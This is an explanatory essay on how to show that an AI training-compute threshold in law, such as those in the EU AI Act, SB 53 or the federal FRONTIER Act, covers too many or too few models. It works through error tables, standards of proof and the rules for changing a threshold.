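# How to prove that an AI compute threshold catches too many or too few models

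## What a compute threshold is and the two ways it can be wrong

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or executive order. If training an artificial intelligence model takes more operations than that, its developer may have to notify a regulator, publish safety documents, test the model for dangerous abilities or report accidents. Below the threshold, most of these duties don't apply. President Biden set a threshold for the US in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California and New York also contain thresholds, and a bill before Congress would add a federal one.

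Some critics say compute thresholds burden developers of harmless models, and others say they let dangerous models through. Both are factual claims, and anyone who makes one to a regulator, legislature or court will need evidence. The evidence needed depends first on what the threshold measures and what it is for.

### What the number counts

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. In training, the developer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Every adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. Each of these steps on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which defends the use of compute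 thresholds, gives an example. An Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Performing 10^25 operations in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips, and 10^26 would take 530,000. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

A developer can also work out the total from the design of the model. For the usual kind of language model the rule of thumb is

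training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. The six comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter as the model processes a token, and about twice as many again to compute the adjustment. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data comes to 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the European line and below the American ones.

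Thresholds differ in which compute they count. The AI Act's Recital 111 includes the main training run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification by the developer. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, or pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns that stage, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that other firms fine-tune the same model many times. Their figures date from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so whether a model crosses the threshold can now depend on which stages are counted.

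Training compute thresholds don't count the operations a model performs when people use it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the AI Act, the Biden order and the British code of practice don't address this inference compute. He suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. He offers this as an illustration, without measurements, but it shows how a training count could miss a capable system.

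### Why legislators settled on compute

One advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, because they have to budget for the chips. Regulators can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Test results are available only later, and user numbers later still.

Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate. Heim and Koessler contrast it with data quality, which has many dimensions, and with benchmark scores, which go out of date and which a developer might lower to escape regulation without making the model much weaker. Compute is harder to manipulate this way because, with the same algorithms, less compute generally yields a less capable model.

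Outsiders can also check a model's training compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm a total without seeing the customer's data or model design. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates for notable models, although an estimate from public information is weaker evidence than a developer's own records.

The main reason for using compute, and the one the others depend on, is that compute has tracked capability. Researchers have found that a model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions, falls predictably as training compute increases. These patterns are known as scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on useful tasks, and more capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands. Heim and Koessler make this argument but concede that each of these relationships is imperfect, which makes compute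 a "very crude proxy" for risk. Critics such as Sara Hooker think it is too crude to regulate by.

Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold can keep small firms and universities out of scope. On Heim and Koessler's figures, which assume a low rental price and leave out staff and experiments, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 about $70 million. A legislature could instead set the threshold in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it, would apply to systems whose training compute costs over $100 million at US cloud prices. If an operator offers the system to others, the system would also need to have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, while a threshold fixed at 10^26 comes within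 reach of developers with less money.

### The lines in December 2026

Four instruments matter most, and all of them apply to general-purpose models.

| Instrument | Line | Status | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force | A presumption of systemic risk, which the provider may contest. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. |
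| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | A transparency report for each new model and reports of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. |
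| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 operations | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Transparency and incident reports from every covered developer; published frameworks, audits and outside verification as revenue and AI spending rise. |

Under the EU AI Act, crossing 10^25 raises a presumption of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, and the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The American texts use 10^26 as part of a definition, and a model that meets the definition is a "frontier model" even if its test results are reassuring. The thresholds also serve different purposes, since systemic risk covers more than the American term "catastrophic risk". SB 53, in the copy that CounselStack publishes, sets the bar for catastrophic risk at a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more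 than $1 billion in damage, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. The tenfold gap between the thresholds therefore does not prove that one of them is wrong.

The federal row is the least settled. The July text misprints its threshold as 10✖26, which taken literally is 260 operations. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, confirms that 10^26 was intended. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had not appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes. If the bill does not pass before this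 Congress ends in early January, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but it set the pattern. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of adversarial safety tests. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. Its drafters evidently thought that a small specialised model could be dangerous. None of the four instruments in the table has a separate threshold for biological models.

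### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive

The target class of a law of this kind is the set of models it is meant to cover, whatever their compute. A threshold is over-inclusive when it covers models outside the target class, which are its false positives. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to build a general-purpose model, and thorough testing shows that it gives a would-be bomb maker or hacker no more help than a library would. The developer must still meet every duty that comes with crossing the threshold.

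A threshold is under-inclusive when it misses models in the target class. These models are its false negatives. Suppose another developer uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model on data rich in software vulnerabilities, and the model can break into well-defended networks unaided. That model falls below every threshold in the table.

The same threshold can make both errors at once, as every threshold in the table does with this pair of models. No other number would sort the two correctly, because the dangerous model used less compute than the harmless one, so any threshold that catches the dangerous model also catches the harmless one. Whatever the models, moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors together. Raising it takes models out of coverage and brings none in, so false positives can only fall or stay the same and false negatives can only rise or stay the same. Lowering it has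 the opposite effect. A case for a higher number therefore has to show that harmless models sit above 10^26 and also account for any dangerous models that the higher number would stop covering.

A law can miss a model for reasons other than its compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act covers only a "foundation model", which it defines as one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. A specialised protein model falls outside that definition however much compute went into it, so lowering the threshold would not bring it in. Similarly, a developer that crosses 10^26 but has little revenue is exempt from most of the bill's duties, and evidence about compute has no bearing on that exemption.

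### A filter is not a finding of danger

Heim and Koessler's central claim is that a compute threshold should work as an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve a closer look and sets aside the far larger number that almost certainly do not. Evaluations and risk assessments then determine which protective measures a particular model needs. They argue that because compute is a crude measure, it should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that burdensome and final duties should wait for a better measure. They also argue that stricter duties should have a higher threshold.

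Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then studies the site in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, whether or not anyone has shown that the platforms cause harm.

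If the threshold is a filter that selects models for closer review, some false positives are expected, and one harmless model above the threshold doesn't show that it is wrong. A critic would have to show that it catches so many harmless models, at such expense, that the review isn't worthwhile. False negatives are harder to justify because the review can clear a harmless model but can't catch a dangerous one below the threshold, unless the regulator has another way to reach it. The European Commission does, since it can designate a model below the threshold.

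The defence that a compute threshold is only a first filter depends on how well the duties it triggers suit a crude measure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a small developer above 10^26 mainly has to file reports, which suits a crude measure well. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also pay for continuing outside verification. That is a lot to require on the basis of a first filter, even though revenue and spending also help decide who is covered. The bill's strongest power, suspending or restricting a model for longer than a provisional 45 days, requires the Secretary of Commerce to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That finding needs evidence about the particular model, which a filter does not. The EU's approach falls between these, because crossing 10^25 brings a full set of duties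 to evaluate and mitigate risks, but the provider can contest the classification. Heim and Koessler judged in 2024 that the AI Act and the Biden order mostly used their thresholds as filters.

### Burden and standard of proof

How much a critic or a defender of a threshold has to show also depends on three legal concepts that people often confuse. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence; a party that presents none can lose before anyone weighs the other side's. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence does not convince, so the party that carries it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. American lawyers usually rank the standards from lowest to highest. "Some evidence" requires only something in the record that supports the conclusion. "Substantial evidence", the usual test when a court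 reviews an agency's formal findings, requires as much as a reasonable person might accept as adequate. "Preponderance of the evidence" means more likely than not, and "clear and convincing" means highly probable. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is higher still and applies in criminal trials. The EU does not use this ranking; under the AI Act, a provider that contests the presumption must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments".

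The same evidence can meet one standard of proof and fail the next. Three sets of tests that find no dangerous capability in models just above 10^26 are certainly some evidence that the threshold is too low. If the testers made little effort to bring out what the models could do, the tests may fall short of a preponderance of the evidence, and they would hardly be clear and convincing. A law can also say who bears the burden of proof without setting the standard. In a hearing on an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would bear "the burden of justifying the order", according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, which gives no standard of proof.

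## Deciding what the threshold is meant to catch and counting its errors

Showing that a threshold covers the wrong models requires comparing the models it covers with the models the law is meant to cover. Compute figures are enough to identify the first group, but identifying the second depends on the law's purpose. American constitutional lawyers have long reasoned this way. Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek described over-inclusive and under-inclusive laws in a 1949 article on equal protection. According to *Successful Rational Basis Claims* (1999), a law review article also on equal protection, all laws classify, and a classification must be rationally related to a legitimate government purpose.

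The purpose of a threshold also affects whether compute is the right thing to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that thresholds match the regulator's purpose. A legislature that wants to shield start-ups could use headcount or revenue. One that wants to prevent misuse of a particular capability could use test results, and one that fears large-scale disruption could count users. If a legislature uses compute for any of these purposes, it is using a proxy, and the proxy's errors will differ from one purpose to another.

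### Absolute and relative targets

An absolute target is a set of models defined by the harm they could do, regardless of how they compare with other models. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both define one. They require a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Providing information that people can already find in similar form doesn't count, unless the only other source is another foundation model. So a model isn't in the target set just because it can answer exam questions about pathogens.

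The definitions could give different counts because they cover different weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives text includes cyber weapons, while SB 53, in the copy on Counsel Stack, lists only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The House text also requires the model's help to be "not publicly available", and SB 53 requires "expert-level assistance". If a model helped criminals write malware that could do a billion dollars of damage, and the criminals carried out the attack themselves, the model would probably meet the federal definition but not California's.

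Both definitions are also circular. They describe catastrophic risk as a risk from a "frontier model", which by definition is a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Taken literally, this means that no model below the threshold can present catastrophic risk, so the threshold can never catch too few models. Anyone arguing that it misses dangerous models has to apply the harm test without the word "frontier". The FRONTIER Act's rule for updating the number makes most sense on that reading, since it says the number should cover those who present catastrophic risk and no one else.

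A more serious gap is that both texts quantify severity but not likelihood, so a "material" risk could be one in a hundred or one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as a combination of the two and describes how other industries handle it. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Without a figure like this, two analysts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model belongs in the target class, so each should state the likelihood they are assuming.

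A relative target defines a set of models by comparing them with other models. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler think this refers to a group of models that changes over time, because legislators who meant the best models of a particular year would have named the year. The Commission's power to amend the threshold so that it will "reflect the state of the art" supports this reading. Koessler and colleagues point out a similar change in the definition of frontier AI. An earlier version referred to "today's most advanced models", but the version in the commitments that 16 companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit leaves out "today's".

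The EU's basic classification is relative, but the Act also describes systemic risk in terms of effects on the EU market, public health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that contests the presumption could therefore argue about harm.

A relative target needs a rule for how close to the best model counts as close enough, and the proposals vary:

- Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would score models on a basket of standard tests and compare the weighted total with a reference model's. They use OpenAI's GPT-4o to illustrate, leave the real choice to the regulator, and recommend an update every six months.
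- *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a limit of 12 months behind the state of the art, with a warning that any single cut-off has problems.
- Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's research centre called *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, would aim for the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

These rules would select different models from the same market. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), there is no agreed definition of frontier AI, because some definitions use relative capability, some add severe risk, and some use training compute. A definition based on compute cannot help to judge a compute threshold, since a threshold of 10^26 makes no errors if the target class is "models above 10^26".

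### One model under both targets

Whether a threshold classifies a model correctly depends on the target, as Llama 3.1 405B shows. Erben and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. When Meta released it in July 2024, it was close to the best models on standard tests, so the European threshold correctly covered it under the relative target.

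Under the absolute target, whether a threshold classified a model correctly depends on what the model could do. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that some companies with models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations had reported finding no dangerous capabilities. If Llama 3.1 405B had none, the European threshold wrongly covered it and the American thresholds rightly left it out. A different target could change that verdict without any change in the model's compute or test results.

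Whether a model counts as a false positive can also depend on the date. By December 2026 newer models had far overtaken Llama 3.1 405B, so if the relative target moves with the best models, Llama was once rightly covered but has since become a false positive, though the model itself hasn't changed. An absolute target can still include a model that is far behind the best ones. For example, if the best model of 2027 is the first able to carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack unaided, a cheap model that matches it in 2030 could do the same damage, even if the best models are far ahead by then and the relative target no longer includes it.

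Even an absolute target can change over time, because it concerns harm, which depends partly on the world around the model. Erben and colleagues note that a capability may become less worrying as society builds defences against it. If network owners had fixed the relevant weaknesses by 2030, the cheap model might no longer present catastrophic risk.

### The error table

Once the target class is fixed, every model goes into one of four cells.

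| | In the target class | Outside the target class |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered by the threshold** | True positive | False positive |
| **Not covered** | False negative (a miss) | True negative |

Three ratios summarise the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of target models that the threshold covers: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of other models that it leaves alone: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).
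- Precision is the share of covered models that belong in the target class: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

In an invented example, 10 of the 100 general-purpose models on the market are dangerous enough to meet an absolute target. A threshold of 10^25 covers 40 models, 9 of them dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 covers 12 models, 7 of them dangerous.

| | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
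| Dangerous and covered | 9 | 7 |
| Harmless but covered | 31 | 5 |
| Dangerous but missed | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless and left alone | 59 | 85 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 66% | 94% |
| Precision | 22.5% | 58% |

The higher threshold has better specificity and precision, and the lower one has better sensitivity. Critics and defenders of the lower threshold could both cite accurate figures, because more than three-quarters of the models it covers are harmless, but only 1 in 60 of the models it doesn't cover is dangerous.

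The share of models sorted correctly is a poor way to choose between the two thresholds. It is 68% for the lower threshold and 92% for the higher one, but a law that covered nothing would score 90%, since 90 of the 100 models are harmless. Specificity can also mislead, because it depends on which models are counted. Adding 900 small, harmless hobbyist models far below 10^25 would raise the lower threshold's specificity from 66% to 97%. The threshold would still cover 31 harmless models, and its precision and sensitivity would not change. Both sides should therefore agree on which models to count before they compare percentages.

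Precision is easier to estimate than sensitivity. Developers above the threshold have to report on their models, and a critic can start from those reports. Estimating sensitivity requires finding the dangerous models below the threshold, whose developers mostly have no duty to test or report. Neither figure is well established for the thresholds now in law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists unverified assumptions behind the European threshold, including that it meaningfully separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones.

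### When a higher threshold is worth the extra misses

In the invented example, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 removes 26 false positives and adds 2 misses. Let F be the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss. The change pays if

26 × F > 2 × M, that is, if M < 13 × F.

The higher threshold is better unless a miss is more than 13 times as bad as a false positive, in which case the lower one is better.

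The calculation uses only the 28 models between the two thresholds, because the change doesn't affect the other 72. Someone who wants to raise a threshold can therefore concentrate on testing the models it would no longer catch. Small mistakes in that testing can change the result substantially. If testers missed one dangerous model, the true split would be 25 harmless and 3 dangerous, and the break-even ratio would fall from 13 to about 8. If they wrongly classed one harmless model as dangerous, the true split would be 27 to 1, and the ratio would rise to 27.

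The burden of a false positive depends on what the law requires of the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework and pay an independent auditor every year. The framework covers all the developer's frontier models and the audit checks compliance with it, so a second harmless model may add little expense. The burden is greater for a developer that has no dangerous models and comes under the law only because of a harmless one. None of the four main instruments requires a licence before release, but under a law that did, each harmless model could be delayed by months.

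The cost of a miss also depends on the duty, because it includes only the harm that covering the model would have prevented. A duty to publish a report, for example, won't stop every attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a billion-dollar incident, an expected loss of $50 million.

| Duty | Cost per harmless model | Expected harm prevented per dangerous model | Ratio | Better threshold |
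|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published report | $100,000 | $5 million (a tenth of the risk) | 50 | 10^25 |
| Licence | $5 million | $25 million (half of the risk) | 5 | 10^26 |

The models and the danger are the same in both rows, but the better threshold differs. Strictly, the cost of a miss should be reduced by the compliance costs that the missed developer avoids. If those equal the compliance costs for a harmless model, the ratios become 49 and 4, and the better threshold in each row stays the same.

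This is why Heim and Koessler say that, "all else equal", stricter duties call for a higher threshold. In the invented figures, the licence costs fifty times as much as the report but prevents only five times as much harm. A low threshold could still be better for a strict duty that cost little for harmless models and was very effective on dangerous ones.

The break-even ratio comes from evidence, but weighing misses against false positives is partly a matter of judgement, especially when the comparison involves deaths. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that stakeholders may differ in their willingness to accept undue audits or missed dangers. A start-up and a public health agency could accept the same table and want different thresholds. A technical expert can testify that raising the threshold would release 26 harmless models and 2 dangerous ones, but the legislature or regulator must decide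 whether that is a good exchange. An expert who recommends a threshold should state how many false positives they would accept to avoid one miss.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish compute thresholds from two other kinds that governments and companies use, and argue that none can substitute for another.

| Threshold | What it measures | Its job, according to Koessler and colleagues |
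|---|---|---|
| Risk | Estimated likelihood and severity of harm | The ideal basis for deciding when more safety measures are needed, but estimates are still too unreliable to decide alone |
| Capability | What the model can do | The main trigger for more safety measures, including a pause |
| Compute | Operations used in training | A first filter for models that need scrutiny and some precautions |

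A risk threshold might limit how much an AI model may raise the chance of a biological attack. Analysts can model how such an attack could happen, work out what ability would push the risk over that limit, and use that ability as the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues say that a compute threshold, by contrast, should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

In the error table, a risk threshold can define the target class, including how likely harm must be, which the statutes leave open. Capability tests help decide whether a model belongs in that class. The compute threshold decides whether the law covers the model, so its errors are the ones being counted. The capability tests can also be wrong. If they miss a covered model's dangerous ability, that model will be wrongly counted as a false positive.

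Whether a complaint about a threshold is fair depends on what the threshold is used for. Catching a harmless model above 10^25 is a minor error if the law uses the number only to decide whose models to test. It would be a much more serious error if the law banned the release of every model above 10^25, and so used compute as a capability threshold.

Combining compute with tests can reduce both kinds of error. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests thresholds based jointly on compute and evaluation results, which might improve on either measure alone without making anything worse. In the invented market, suppose all 40 models above 10^25 take a test, and only those that fail it face heavy duties. The test catches 8 of the 9 dangerous models and wrongly fails 3 of the 31 harmless ones. Counting the dangerous model below 10^25, this rule misses 2 dangerous models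 and wrongly burdens 3 harmless ones, while a single threshold at 10^26 misses 3 and wrongly burdens 5. However, the 28 models between 10^25 and 10^26, which the single threshold would leave alone, have to take the test, and the combined rule would lose its advantage if the test were poor.

### Two ways the count goes wrong

Only wrongly covered models show that a threshold misclassifies, but critics often count all the covered ones. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 "would capture too many models", including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risk. This combines two arguments. The first is that a regulator can evaluate only so many models properly, and aggressive projections put hundreds above 10^25 by 2026. That is a legitimate reason for a higher threshold, but it would apply even if every one of those models were dangerous.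 The second argument, about older models, concerns misclassification, and proving it would take a list of the models and evidence about each.

A growing number of covered models doesn't prove that a threshold catches too many. If the number above 10^25 in the invented market doubled from 40 to 80 while the number of dangerous ones rose from 9 to 30, precision would improve from 22.5% to 37.5%. A short list doesn't show that a threshold is accurate either. In the original market, the 10^26 threshold covers only 12 models but misses 3 of the 10 dangerous ones.

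The other mistake is to change the target partway through. A critic might object to covering an old model above 10^25 because it is far behind the best, which assumes a relative target, and then object to covering a new one because tests found it harmless, which assumes an absolute target. Either objection could be sound under its own target, but a critic who uses both counts every covered model as an error unless it is both advanced and dangerous. A defender can do the opposite, justifying coverage of the harmless new model because it is advanced and of an outdated one because it is dangerous.

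Some more invented numbers show how far this can distort the result. Say that 15 of the 40 models above 10^25 are among the most advanced, 9 are dangerous, and 6 are both. The false positives then come to:

- 31 under the absolute target
- 25 under the relative target
- 34 for the critic who switches between them
- 22 for the defender who switches between them

An advocate can avoid this by writing down the target, the likelihood of harm that counts as material, and the date of the comparison before classifying any model. If it is unclear which target a court or regulator will adopt, the advocate can prepare a complete table for each and keep the figures separate.

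## What the law requires before a threshold is raised or lowered

An error count can show that a threshold is in the wrong place, but only someone with legal authority can change it. Laws differ on who has that authority, what they must find before using it, and whether they can both raise and lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but its rules on these points are more detailed than those in SB 53 or earlier federal proposals, so it is a good guide to what a person asking for a change may have to prove.

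### Raising the number under the FRONTIER Act

Under Section 3(f) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold. The Under Secretary may also increase the revenue and spending figures that decide which developers count as large or very large. The section gives no power to decrease any of these figures.

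The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to leave out those whose activities do not. The bill doesn't specify how much each kind of error counts. In the invented market used earlier, a threshold of 10^26 covers 7 dangerous models and 5 harmless ones, and misses 3 dangerous ones. If a threshold of 10^27 would cover only 4 models, all dangerous, raising it to that level would remove 5 false positives and add 3 misses, cutting total errors from 8 to 6. If "best calculated" means the fewest errors, the Under Secretary should raise the threshold. If a miss is more than 1.67 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold should stay where it is.

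The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, changes in the cost of developing models, inflation, and the effect on "the entities subject to sections 5 and 6". Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But cheaper chips let smaller firms reach 10^26, and if those firms' models are harmless, that is a reason to raise it. Inflation matters mainly for the dollar figures. The Under Secretary has no power to lower the compute threshold, even though better algorithms are the factor most likely to make it miss dangerous models.

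The reference to sections 5 and 6 may be a drafting error. Section 5 covers outside verification for very large developers, and section 6 only says that duties accumulate from one tier to the next. Section 4 covers the reports that small developers must file, so on a literal reading the Under Secretary need not consider how an increase would affect them. The bill also refers to "subsection (l)" of a section that has numbered paragraphs, apparently meaning the twelfth paragraph.

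At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the decision and its basis on the Commerce Department's website. An increase must go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and responds to them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on drafting these definitions, that process takes several months to several years, and White House review of an economically significant rule typically adds several months. The FRONTIER Act then requires at least 180 days between the final rule and its effective date. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027 and the Under Secretary used the full two years, the first review would appear in mid-2029. After a year of rulemaking and the 180-day wait, a new threshold would take effect around the end of 2030, although the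 Under Secretary could start sooner. The new threshold would apply only to duties that arise after it takes effect, so a developer that had already broken a rule would remain liable.

A developer that proves the threshold catches too many models still has no right to an increase, because the Under Secretary "may" raise the number but doesn't have to. Federal law lets anyone petition an agency to change a rule, and the agency has to answer, but courts rarely overturn a refusal. A developer that mainly objects to the cost of audits might do better to ask for higher revenue or spending thresholds. These would move it out of the more heavily regulated tiers but keep all its models under the reporting duties, so opponents would have less basis for arguing that the change lets models go unreported.

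The bill also doesn't say whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase. Agencies can normally repeal their own rules, so the Under Secretary could argue that repealing a rule that set the threshold at 10^27 would only restore the 10^26 that Congress chose. A developer would answer that this is a decrease and that the bill authorises only increases. If the developer is right, a mistaken increase would last until Congress changed the law or a court struck down the rule. Opponents of an increase can fairly raise that risk in their comments.

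### Proving under-inclusion when the number can only go up

Suppose testers proved that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack unaided. The threshold would then leave out a model that presents catastrophic risk under the bill's own test, but the Under Secretary still could not lower it.

An Under Secretary might claim an implied power to act, but such claims have become harder to win since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. Before then, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a 2010 Department of Energy rule that defined a "small electric motor" as one of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A trade association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small, and lost because the court deferred to the agency.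 Today, a court that found no delegated power to define the term would choose whichever definition better fit the statute. The FRONTIER Act is clearer than the motor statute because it uses the word "increase".

Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary can change the quantity of training compute but can't replace it with a better measure, start counting inference compute or add a capability test. *Legal Considerations* warns that a power to update a compute figure might not let an agency respond to a technical breakthrough by considering other factors.

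Evidence that a threshold would miss dangerous models would still be useful for opposing an increase. If tests show that models between 10^26 and 10^27 are dangerous, an Under Secretary who raised the threshold to 10^27 would have to explain why that was the best level. Evidence about models below 10^26 is less directly relevant, but it can show that developers are reaching dangerous capabilities with less and less compute, and it would help anyone asking Congress to amend the figure. A power only to raise the threshold appeals to developers, who can train below 10^26 knowing that only Congress can extend the law to them.

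Evidence against a threshold could also go to state legislatures, but the July text would probably prevent most state action on it. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum amount of compute. A state that required a company to disclose its safety tests on a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore probably break federal law, even though the federal duties don't apply to that model. States could still enforce general laws, such as criminal and consumer protection laws, and regulate how people use AI. Under Rep. Trahan's revised outline, which would allow stricter state laws, proof that the federal threshold catches too few models could still persuade a state to set a lower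 one.

### Emergency orders and the Secretary's burden

The FRONTIER Act is more explicit about the proof needed to stop a particular model. The Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

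The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence." Federal procurement rules use the phrase as the standard for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. That is a lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary would bear the burden of proof but wouldn't have to show that catastrophe was more likely than not. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer.

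A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. A developer has a harder task in court than at the hearing, because the court can set a final order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The developer therefore has to find a fault in the Secretary's reasoning.

Section 3(f) has no equivalent of the hearing rule and doesn't assign anyone the burden of proving that a threshold is wrong. The bill requires the government to justify stopping one model for a few weeks, but doesn't specify who must justify exempting a whole group of models from its duties.

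Emergency orders are a poor substitute for a lower threshold because the Secretary can issue them only against a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the named model and any model later trained in substantial part on its outputs, even one that took only 10^24 operations. However, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. The Secretary could not use this section against an unrelated company that built an equally dangerous small model from scratch.

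Emergency orders could also provide evidence about the threshold. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, and each must include the factual basis for the finding. A well-supported order against a model slightly above 10^26 would make raising the threshold much harder to defend.

### The June draft and the bill's prospects

In June, the sponsors released a broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which had the same threshold of 10^26 but defined catastrophic risk differently. The June definition left out cyber weapons, did not require the harm to come from a single incident and had no exclusion for information that people can find elsewhere in similar form. Tests of whether a model helps human attackers build cyber weapons would therefore count for more under the July definition. The threshold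 stayed the same when the definition changed, which suggests that the drafters didn't derive one from the other.

The June draft exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year. The July bill instead gives small developers its lightest duties, so a harmless model above 10^26 would bring a small firm under the law. The June draft's restrictions on state law would have lasted three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, while those in the July bill have no end date.

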